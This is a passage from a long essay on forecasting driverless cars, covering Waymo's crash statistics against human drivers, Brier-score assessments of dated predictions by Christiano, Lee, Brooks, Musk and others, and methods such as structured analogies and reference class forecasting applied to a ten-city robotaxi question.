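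These comparisons depend on how researchers count human crashes. Driverless car companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for the missing reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

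Another common mistake is to compare a driverless fleet's crash rate with the number of crashes per mile among human drivers, which makes the fleet look worse than it is. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile, which is a higher rate because one crash can involve several vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

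Waymo produced most of this research itself, so the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is especially useful. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

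The institute's results vary a lot by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Waymo adjusts its comparison towards the busier streets where its cars spend most of their time, while the institute used averages for the whole urban area, including much quieter places.

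Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with someone aboard raised the driverless injury share to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This is a problem for anyone who judges safety by how often crashes cause injuries, but a smaller one for Waymo's overall record, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

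Jang's results also suggest that driverless cars drive differently from humans. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, so the difference probably isn't due to driverless cars braking hard and being hit more often.

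It is still too early to tell about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test, though it has now covered roughly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That calculation applies only if there are no deaths. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was waiting at a red light and was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that were somebody else's fault.

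Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways and snow, and it can't be extended to other companies, because they don't publish comparable mileage. But it provides good evidence, which the races and test miles did not, that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on city streets in these places.

### Which number to extrapolate

A forecaster should extrapolate the quantity that has to reach some threshold before a company or regulator will allow driverless cars on the road. Distance in a race and total test miles were easy to find and rose quickly, but neither determined whether anyone could remove the driver.

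A forecast of when cars can drive without a person in the seat needs to count the failures that keep the driver there, which are those in which the car carries on and would hit something, or stops somewhere dangerous. How often a car needs help is a poor measure, because a car that notices it is confused and stops safely can carry passengers today. Waymo's remote staff in California still deal with a stopped car about once every 200 miles, which makes the service in 2026 look worse than Google's test cars in 2015, although the two counts record different things. The 13 simulated contacts in Google's first filing were a much better guide to the dangerous failures than the 341 disengagements, but few forecasters quoted them.

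It also helps to ask who picked the roads, whether the team could discard a bad run, and who decided what counted as a failure. In August 2012, a month before Brin's forecast, Google announced that its cars had driven 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control. At the average American crash rate, human drivers would cover that distance without a crash 57% of the time, and Google's cars had trained people on board to prevent one. The cars could therefore have had this record even if they drove much worse than humans.

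Even the right kind of calculation would have given only a rough date. A forecaster who started from one disengagement per 1,200 miles in 2015, and assumed that the distance between disengagements would double every year, would have expected one per million miles in about 2025. That is five years after Waymo opened near Phoenix and one year after it opened to everyone in San Francisco. The forecast is close for San Francisco partly by luck, since a million miles is just a round number. It is further off for Phoenix because a company can start where the streets are wide and the weather is dry, and reach the failure rate it needs there years earlier.

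## Scoring the forecasters who staked a date or a probability

A few forecasters bet money on a date, gave a probability, or promised to check their predictions every year. This makes their errors harder to excuse than if they had given only a rough date. By December 2026 we can score most of their predictions.

### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%, but by 2018 he put it below 50%. He conceded when the deadline came, and thought only Phoenix might have met the terms (Christiano 2023). One reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or seemed likely to, but Christiano would have lost even if all eight had counted.

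He reasoned mostly about other forecasters. He thought that seven years was a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't do yet. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He now thinks he should have said 30–40%, partly because the sceptics knew about real obstacles that they couldn't easily put into words.

In the comments on that post, he also gave a median forecast of another two and a half years, or about January 2026, for 10 of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo served only six metropolitan areas by then, so the date was too early, but by how much depends on which cities count.

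If invited riders count, Waymo served nine of the 50 largest cities on 24 February 2026. Waymo's own total of ten includes Orlando, which is too small to qualify. San José makes ten if it counts separately from San Francisco, as it does in population rankings. If the service must be open to everyone and San José doesn't count separately, Waymo reached ten no later than 14 October, when San Antonio and San Diego opened to everyone. Nashville had opened to everyone by 29 June, according to *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (Byrom, 2026). Whether invited riders count matters less than it sounds, because Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list in Dallas before it opened to everyone there.

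Christiano's median was therefore one to nine months early. That is a good result, since half of all outcomes should fall after a median. He also said he would bet at even odds on July 2028, and he would already have won that bet.

Some of Christiano's original bets had a stricter condition, that the service must cover more than half of a city's commutes. His median for that was three and a half years, or about January 2027, which is probably too early as well. In June, Nashville's service covered 60 of the city's nearly 500 square miles. Christiano had raised both medians within a minute of posting them, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable his estimates were.

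### What one miss is worth

The Brier score turns a result like this into a number, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Ten cities by July 2023 did not happen, which gives these scores:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 40% |
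| 30% | 0.09 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 90% |

The score gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If the real chance of the event is q, the average score works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can control. The second part is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Christiano wrote that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, although 10% scored much better. If the right probability was 35%, the middle of his hindsight range, both forecasts were off by 25 percentage points, and each would have an expected Brier score 0.0625 worse than a forecast of 35%. The 10% forecast did better in 2023 because the event didn't happen, which on that assumption had about a two-in-three chance.

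One miss is also weak evidence about which forecaster was the better judge. The 30% forecaster gave a probability of 0.7 to what happened, and the 60% forecaster gave it 0.4, so the odds shift towards the 30% forecaster by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better judge should now be 64% confident that it was the 30% forecaster.

If 30% is the right probability for events like this, some of them will happen, and those will favour the worse forecaster. It would take about 16 independent forecasts, on average, for the results to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Christiano's dozen bets amount to far fewer than 16 independent forecasts, because nearly all of them were on the same event.

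### A ride from Washington to Philadelphia

The oldest of these bets dates from November 2010, according to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010). The journalist Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, and Timothy Lee, who wrote about technology, bet him $500 that she would. Lee (2010) set out the terms in *A Bet*, including the judge they had named. For Avent to win, someone with no licence must be able, on her sixteenth birthday in 2026, to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car must be commercially available, to buy or hire, and nobody may help guide it "either in the car or over the air".

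Lee was right. Waymo served neither city in 2026, and nobody sold a car that could make the trip.

His reasons held up less well than his answer. He was right to expect that bad weather and rare situations would take a lot of work, and that going from prototype to product would take longer than people thought. He also pointed out, as Litman later did, that consumer electronics advance quickly partly because their failures are harmless. But he relied heavily on regulators being slow. He argued that the policy debate wouldn't begin in earnest until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers, which he put at least a decade away, and that officials would then delay for years more. California legalised testing less than two years after the bet. In the comments he guessed that an authoritarian Asian government, such as China's or Singapore's, would go first, but Waymo's first public service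 was in the suburbs of Phoenix.

The choice of route also helped him, as one commenter suspected at the time. If the bet had named San Francisco and San José, which Waymo's service area connects, Lee and Avent might now be arguing about whether remote assistance counts as guiding the car.

### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

Rodney Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. He explains that he was estimating several separate speeds, including those of new research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment, and that people go wrong by assuming these are the same.

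| Event | No earlier than | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| The same in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco in 2024 |
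| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks's date for ten cities looks excellent, especially beside Christiano's, but he described the service wrongly. He expected it to start with something like bus stops, using cars that people would drive themselves at other times. Riders would get a free choice of stops only years later. Waymo offered something close to free choice before it had reached five cities. Brooks still doesn't count his 2032 prediction as wrong.

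In the summer of 2026, Brooks marked his 50-city prediction as correct about 18 months early (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He also relaxed its terms to allow remote assistance, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He reasoned that Waymo would double its cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't then multiply them by five in 2027. Waymo instead tripled them to 15. To reach 50, it would still have to add 35 in 2027 after adding ten in 2026, so Brooks will very probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

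A "no earlier than" prediction can be wrong only if the event happens too early. Brooks counts his electric car prediction as correct, and by its terms it is, although he says he was far too optimistic. "No earlier than 2100" would also have been correct. Only one of the 18 predictions in his self-driving table also has a latest date. He said some city would close a sizeable area to human drivers between 2027 and 2031, and he now thinks the later date is "in grave danger". That prediction is the most informative in the table because it can be wrong if the event happens too early or too late. None of the 18 has a probability attached, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them without inventing probabilities.

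His newer judgments about Tesla have held up poorly. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox would matter in the US, that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By December Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, including some Cybercabs with no steering wheel.

### Dates from the companies

Carmakers and technology companies had a worse record than any of these outsiders. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions senior executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true. He chose the predictions and judges them strictly, but other lists look similar. Gizmodo Australia reports that Lyft's president said in 2016 that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years, and that a Baidu executive promised in 2015 to sell driverless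 cars to Chinese consumers by 2020.

Elon Musk has given more dates than anyone. *Envisioning Automated Vehicles within the Built Environment* (Milakis, 2014) lists an early forecast, that an autopilot would handle 90% of miles by 2017. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 cars in its Austin service by the end of the year. A month later he said only that the fleet would double, which meant about 60 cars. He also wanted the service to be in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them in time.

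On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). If he is wrong, his Brier score for the forecast will be 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. But Musk hasn't said whether the software counts as working in a country that doesn't allow it. At the same meeting he was much more cautious about selling the Cybercab to individuals, and expected Tesla to keep most of the fleet.

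The failure of Musk's old dates isn't enough reason to dismiss the new one. Kahneman and Tversky suggested estimating how late projects run, and Musk's delays have become shorter. Tesla first gave rides without an employee on board more than five years after the year for which he had promised a million robotaxis. It expanded to seven cities about 11 months after the deadline he set in 2025, although they weren't all the cities he had named. Applying either delay to the December forecast would mean expecting at least some of what he promised between late 2028 and the early 2030s.

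Bettors were more cautious than Elon Musk about Tesla's robotaxi launch. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of June 2025 that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a launch in July at less than one in three. The bet excluded services for employees or invited testers. When Tesla started carrying invited riders in Austin in June, its share price rose but the odds of a qualifying launch fell. Tesla was still choosing its riders in July, so the launch did not qualify, and a forecast of one in three gets a Brier score of 0.11.

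Honda did far better with a much smaller promise. In 2017 it expected to have a level 3 car on the market by 2020, and its Legend came out in March 2021, about three months late. The car drove itself only in slow traffic on motorways, and Honda leased 100 of them in Japan. But narrow promises can also fail. Audi announced a very similar traffic-jam feature in 2017 and gave up on it in 2020.

McKinsey also benefited from narrow terms. In a 2017 article that Gizmodo Australia quotes, it correctly said that level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first for specific uses in specific places. A year earlier, the firm had said that up to 15% of new cars could be fully autonomous in 2030.

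### An open bet on level 5

Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, has a $10,000 bet with the game programmer John Carmack, payable to the winner's chosen charity. Carmack wins if level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten most populous US cities by 1 January 2030. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines level 5 as driving under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, with no human attention during the trip. Atwood bet against cars reaching that level in time because he thinks everyone underestimates the problem.

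Carmack would have won his bet with Atwood years early if the terms had said level 4 instead of level 5. By October 2026 Waymo was open to everyone in six of the ten largest US cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Under the actual terms, Atwood is the clear favourite, because Waymo's cars work only inside mapped areas and nobody has put a level 5 car on the market.

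*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2025), a summary written by ChatGPT and posted on Atwood's forum, suggested that momentum might shift to Carmack if driverless services were spreading to more cities and handling bad weather by 2027. The services have spread, but a company can open in more cities without getting closer to level 5, so the number of cities is a poor guide to who will win the bet.

### Whether the experts were optimistic

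Christiano disputes the usual story that experts were wildly optimistic about driverless cars. In 2016, almost everyone he asked thought a 50% chance of driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on the cars thought that number was crazy. He attributes the story to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. His conversations are a small and unusual sample, but his claim can be checked against several surveys from the time.

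Steven Underwood, of the University of Michigan-Dearborn, ran the most useful survey. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *The road ahead*, from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, describes interviews with 20 leading experts and a follow-up survey of more than 200 people at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco in July 2014. That year the IEEE, the engineers' organisation, surveyed another group of more than 200, which included students as well as researchers (IEEE 2014). *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* surveyed the general public.

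| Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Underwood, in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, 2014 | Cars that drive themselves in urban areas | In about 10 years |
| The same study | Something like an automated taxi | In at least 15 years |
| About 500 people at the 2014 symposium | When they would let a car with no driver take their children to school | 2030 or later for over half of them, and never for about a tenth |
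| IEEE, 2014 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals | By 2035 |
| 18,970 people in 128 countries, 2014–2019 | Most cars in their country able to drive fully automatically | Median 2030 |

For researchers and engineers, these results support Christiano. If anything, they were too pessimistic about taxis, since Waymo opened its service only six years after a survey in which they predicted at least 15. They also got the order wrong. They expected self-driving city cars about five years before driverless taxis, but in 2026 the taxis are in service and the cars are still not for sale. Underwood's experts agreed much less about these dates than about motorway driving, and WardsAuto reports votes for urban cars ranging from 2019 to around 2030. The general public was far more optimistic. Its median date for *most* cars to be self-driving was 2030, which has no chance of coming true.

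Many companies also gave specific, optimistic dates, which Christiano dismisses too quickly. Milakis's list of company dates, from a workshop attached to the same 2014 symposium, has Google releasing its technology by 2018. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* cites an analysis of carmakers' public statements that put level 4 at about 2020 and level 5 five years later. An independent analyst told Greentech Media that a few years earlier most people would have said 2020 even for level 5. Her recollection doesn't match Underwood's results, but it may match what people said on stage. According to WardsAuto (2014), Underwood himself told an industry conference that 2020 was the date for "all these systems", although his own experts had given much later dates for the hardest ones.

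None of these surveys included a question about ten cities by 2023, so we can't tell from them whether 60% was far from what experts thought at the time. They do suggest that forecasters who want expert opinion should look for surveys that define the event, because conference speeches and company announcements from the same year can be a decade more optimistic.

### Good habits or a late technology

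The forecasts that held up best tended to have narrow terms, to treat the speed of research separately from the speed of rollout, and to come from people with nothing to sell. The record can't establish that these traits made the forecasts accurate.

All of these forecasts depended heavily on one thing, how quickly cars became reliable enough to drive without a human. If that had happened in 2018, the executives would look far-sighted, and Brooks and Lee would look like people who had missed the obvious. When the scores of n forecasts all have the same correlation r with one another, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

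n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.8, which is a plausible guess, 20 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding a hundred more forecasts of driverless cars would hardly change that figure.

Forecasters with these habits also tended to predict later dates. Those with nothing to sell were mostly more pessimistic, and the technology came late, so we can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of pessimism. But Honda had a product to sell and was nearly right, and Waymo, with even more at stake, promised five new cities for 2026 and opened ten. Christiano and Carmack had no product to sell, but Christiano lost his bet and Carmack will probably lose his.

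Forecasters who have used the same habits in several fields provide better evidence. Brooks also made dated predictions about robotics and spaceflight in 2018, and he judges that he was slightly too optimistic overall. But he scores his own predictions, and most of those he has scored could be wrong only by being too pessimistic. He admits he didn't foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew 38% a year for eight years. That doesn't count against him in the tables because he had made no prediction about it.

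## How to choose and weight several analogies

Many forecasters of driverless cars each argued from a single kind of comparison. Researchers have tested three procedures for using several comparisons at once: structured analogies, similarity-weighted averages and reference class forecasting. They ran most of the tests on disputes, films and construction projects, which differ from new technologies in important ways.

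### Structured analogies

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) says that people who forecast by analogy tend to find one case that supports their view and then stop looking. One of its examples is an oil refinery in Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved based on a single comparison, the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

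In Green and Armstrong's procedure, an administrator describes the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each one resembles the situation and how it differs, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the situation's possible outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand. Green and Armstrong's rule was to forecast the outcome matched to the case the expert rated most similar.

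They tried this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes. Experts using only their own judgment picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. The rule was right 46% of the time. The version published in 2007, *Structured analogies for forecasting*, gives the same figures.

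The rule did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but its lead shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 10 without the dam conflict. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and people who can think of analogies may be better forecasters regardless of method.

Another of their results avoids that problem because it compares two forecasts from the same people. After listing their analogies, the experts gave their own forecasts, which contradicted the analogies in 22 cases. The experts were right in 25% of those cases, whereas the rule would have been right in 45%. Experts seem to be better at remembering useful cases than at drawing conclusions from them.

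Experts who thought of at least two analogies forecast more accurately than those who thought of one (56% against 38%), but long experience in managing conflicts didn't help. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, but these were right only 39% or 40% of the time, less often than forecasts based on the closest case alone.

Strikes and takeovers happen every year, and many of the experts had been through one, but nobody in 2016 had been through an earlier launch of driverless taxis. The experts also chose among a few listed outcomes with no dates attached, while a technology forecaster usually has to say when something will happen.

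### Similarity-weighted averages

If the outcome is a number, a forecaster can average the earlier cases and give the most similar ones more weight. With similarity ratings s and outcomes y for n earlier cases, the forecast is

(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $250 million, and viewers rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 5 and 2. Weighting the earnings by these ratings gives a forecast of (320 + 500 + 500)/15, or $88 million, compared with $130 million for a plain average.

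*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that weighting earlier films by similarity predicted film revenues better than regression models, which use a film's measurable features. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a test with 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot and stars and rated its similarity to earlier films. Averages of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by these ratings, were on average twice as accurate as forecasts based on expert opinion and regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The sample was small, and two of the article's three authors had run the test themselves.

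The 2012 study also looked at private-equity investments and found that a whole reference class gave better results than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar comparison at a private-equity company. A team planned an investment step by step and expected a return of about 50%, then found that this was more than double the return on similar investments. The investment was still running, so the exercise shows that the team was optimistic compared with the class, but not that a forecast based on the class would have been accurate.

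Averaging did well for films and badly for conflicts. This may be because the conflict study had only about two analogies per forecast, too few for errors to cancel out. Or averaging may suit amounts of money better than a choice between a strike and a settlement. Neither study can show which explanation is right.

A film studio can compare a new film with hundreds of earlier ones, all of which earned money in much the same way. McKinsey Quarterly nevertheless argues that even a groundbreaking invention has a reference class. Its example is EMI, the music company, which launched a medical scanner in the 1970s, lost the market to firms with better sales networks, and eventually withdrew. EMI's reference class is easy to pick now that the outcome is known, but a forecaster in the 1970s would have had to decide whether the company belonged with inventors who beat larger rivals or with those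 who lost to them.

### Reference class forecasting of project costs

Bent Flyvbjerg's method for construction projects has been used the most in practice. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one overran its budget, and uses that distribution to estimate the new project's likely overrun. *From Nobel Prize to project management* gives average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. How much the planner adds to the original estimate depends on how much risk of an overrun they accept. For a British rail project first estimated at £4 billion, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds £1.6 billion for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £2.7 billion for a 90% chance.

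Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, so it could be tested on forecasts that planners had actually used. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 39 large British transport projects approved after that date, and 68 American projects whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. The British projects had an average overrun of 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier government study.

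| | British projects | American projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |

The American shortfall is too large to be bad luck, so those planners were overconfident. The British surplus could be luck, because if each project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, 24 or more of 39 would do so about one time in ten.

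The fall from 38% to 5% is less impressive than it looks. The earlier study covered public projects of many kinds, not just transport. Park also had to leave out projects that were cancelled or unfinished, which probably included some of the worst. And adding a large sum to every budget reduces overruns even if forecasting doesn't improve.

Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The method corrected the average error, which helps a government with dozens of projects much more than someone forecasting a single technology.

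Other tests also favour the method. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with the usual alternatives on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Park objects that tests on finished projects can't show how planners behave when they know someone will adjust their figures. They might, for example, become even more optimistic.

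Edinburgh's trams, the method's first practical case, show how planners can return to the inside view. The project overran by 52% after inflation. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, its planners claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within their funding, although data they already had implied a 20% risk of exceeding it. Their detailed risk analysis seems to have made them more optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that adjusting for a project's special features can bring the bias back unless objective evidence supports the adjustment.

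They also recommend a class of at least 20 to 30 projects, and their own class for the trams had 63. New technologies rarely have that many comparable projects. Flyvbjerg acknowledged in 2006 that classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies and argued that the method helps most with projects that are new to a place but use well-known technology. Waymo's launch in its fifteenth city is such a project, unlike its launch in its first.

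### A procedure for a new technology

A forecaster can still borrow from all three methods. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but most of the steps either have some supporting evidence or address an obvious past mistake.

1. Fix the event and write down its terms.
2. Split it into capability, approval and rollout.
3. List many candidate classes for each stage, including technologies that failed. A list compiled from memory will consist mostly of famous successes.
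4. Rate each class's similarity on causal features before looking up its outcomes. The forecaster should choose the features first too. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, used interviews to identify six such features for projects.
5. Take a distribution from each class. This means finding out how many of its members ever got there, as well as how long the successful ones took.
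6. Weight the classes by a rule chosen beforehand. Then check the answer against equal weights and against the closest class alone, since the closest analogy did best in Green and Armstrong's test.
7. Adjust for inside evidence, and record the size of the adjustment and the reason for it. If the forecaster also has an intuitive estimate, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends correcting it towards the class average, as in Kahneman and Tversky's rule.
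8. Set dates for review, and say in advance what would change the forecast.

### The ten-city question in April 2016

In April 2016 Paul Christiano put the chance of self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023 at 60%. Someone following the eight steps that month would first have defined the forecast's terms. Suppose they counted any service that anyone could hail and that ran with nobody at the wheel, even if it covered only part of a city.

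The next step is to split the question into stages that share the seven years available:

- Capability: by the end of 2020, some company is carrying the public in part of a US metropolitan area with nobody at the wheel.
- Approval: if so, enough states allow this to make ten cities possible.
- Rollout: if both are true, services are open in ten cities by July 2023.

The table lists seven classes for these stages. The ratings and probabilities are invented for illustration. Each weight is the class's similarity rating divided by the total for its stage.

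| Stage | Class | Similarity (0–10) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Vehicles on their own track, such as lifts and metros | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Capability | Machine skills that improve with data and computing, such as speech recognition and Go | 4 | 40% | 60% |
| Capability | New kinds of transport with working prototypes, such as flying cars | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Approval | Services that opened where the law was silent or friendly, such as ride-hailing | 6 | 60% | 90% |
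| Approval | Products whose makers must prove safety first, such as drugs and airliners | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Rollout | App services that use other people's cars, such as Uber | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Rollout | Services that need building work in each city, such as fibre broadband | 6 | 60% | 30% |

The ratings depend on how each class works. Like a car, a metro train can stop when something goes wrong, but pedestrians don't walk in front of it. Go programs were on people's minds that spring because one from Google DeepMind had beaten a champion in March. They improve with data and computing, much as driving software does, but their mistakes don't hurt anyone. Most new kinds of transport needed their own guideways or landing sites, while a driverless car uses ordinary roads.

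That third class also includes failures. Morgantown, West Virginia, has had small driverless vehicles on a guideway since 1975. They work, but hardly any other city has copied them, so a forecaster who listed only successful technologies would leave them out.

For capability, each probability is the product of two estimates, the share of the class that ever succeeded and the share of those successes that came quickly enough. Suppose nearly every track vehicle eventually lost its operator, but only a fifth did so quickly enough. The probability is then about 20%. If 30% of the transport prototypes ever became regular services, half of them in time, the probability is 15%. The two classes give similar forecasts for 2020, but for a distant date like 2060 they would give close to 100% and 30%. A forecaster who recorded only the 20% and 15% would miss that difference.

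The rollout figures come from services that expanded at different speeds. Uber took less than three years to reach ten American cities. Google's fibre broadband had reached only a handful after more than three years, because Google had to lay cables in each one. A driverless taxi company has to map streets, buy cars and build depots, but it doesn't have to lay cables.

The weighted averages are

capability = 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

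approval = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

rollout = 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

ten cities = 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 12%

This estimate is slightly too low, because a company could also launch in 2021 and expand very quickly. Multiplying the probabilities for each stage also magnifies small errors. If each one is 10 percentage points too low, the result should be 22% instead of 12%. Splitting a forecast into many stages can make almost anything look unlikely, so three stages are safer than ten.

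The forecaster then adjusts for inside evidence. In February 2016 the US road safety regulator had told Google that its software could count as a car's driver, and in March General Motors had agreed to buy Cruise. But California's draft rules required a licensed driver in every car, and the people Christiano knew in the industry thought even odds were absurdly high. Suppose the forecaster judges all this evidence to be twice as likely if driverless cars are coming to ten cities as if they aren't. That doubles the odds from about 1 to 7 to 2 to 7, or 22%.

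Starting from the 12% these classes give, Christiano needed very strong evidence to justify his original 60%. The evidence would have to be nearly 11 times as likely if driverless cars were going to reach ten cities as if they were not. For the 30–40% he later thought reasonable, the evidence would have to be three to five times as likely.

### Changing the weights

The table shows how different weights change the 12%, using the same classes and probabilities and before any adjustment for inside evidence.

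| Weights | Capability | Approval | Rollout | Ten cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the similarity ratings | 35% | 70% | 50% | 12% |
| Equal within each stage | 32% | 65% | 55% | 11% |
| 80% on the most favourable class in each stage | 52% | 80% | 70% | 29% |
| 80% on the least favourable class in each stage | 20% | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| Only the most favourable classes | 60% | 90% | 80% | 43% |
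| Only the least favourable classes | 15% | 40% | 30% | 2% |

In the 80% rows, the other classes in a stage share the remaining 20% equally.

The similarity ratings made almost no difference in this example, since equal weights give 11%. Using only the closest class at each stage, as Green and Armstrong did, gives either 5% or 16%, because two capability classes tie for closest.

Forgetting a class can matter more than misjudging its weight. A forecaster who hadn't thought of fibre broadband would have had only Uber as a guide to rollout and reached 20%. That would have been an easy mistake in 2016, when Uber was the obvious comparison for any taxi service. An extra hour looking for classes is probably worth more than an hour refining the weights.

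### The first review

A sensible date for the first review was the end of 2020, the deadline for the capability stage. Waymo had opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public that October, so this stage, which the example gives only a 35% chance, was complete. Arizona, Texas and Florida allowed cars with no driver by then, so the forecaster could reasonably have treated approval as settled too. Only rollout was left, and the forecast would have risen from 12% to 50%.

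That revision would have made the forecast worse. The rollout did not reach ten cities by July 2023, so the original 12% gets a Brier score of about 0.01 and the revised 50% gets 0.25. The original forecast did well partly because it was too pessimistic about capability, which offset its excessive optimism about rollout. The overall score doesn't show these errors, which is a good reason to record and score each stage separately.

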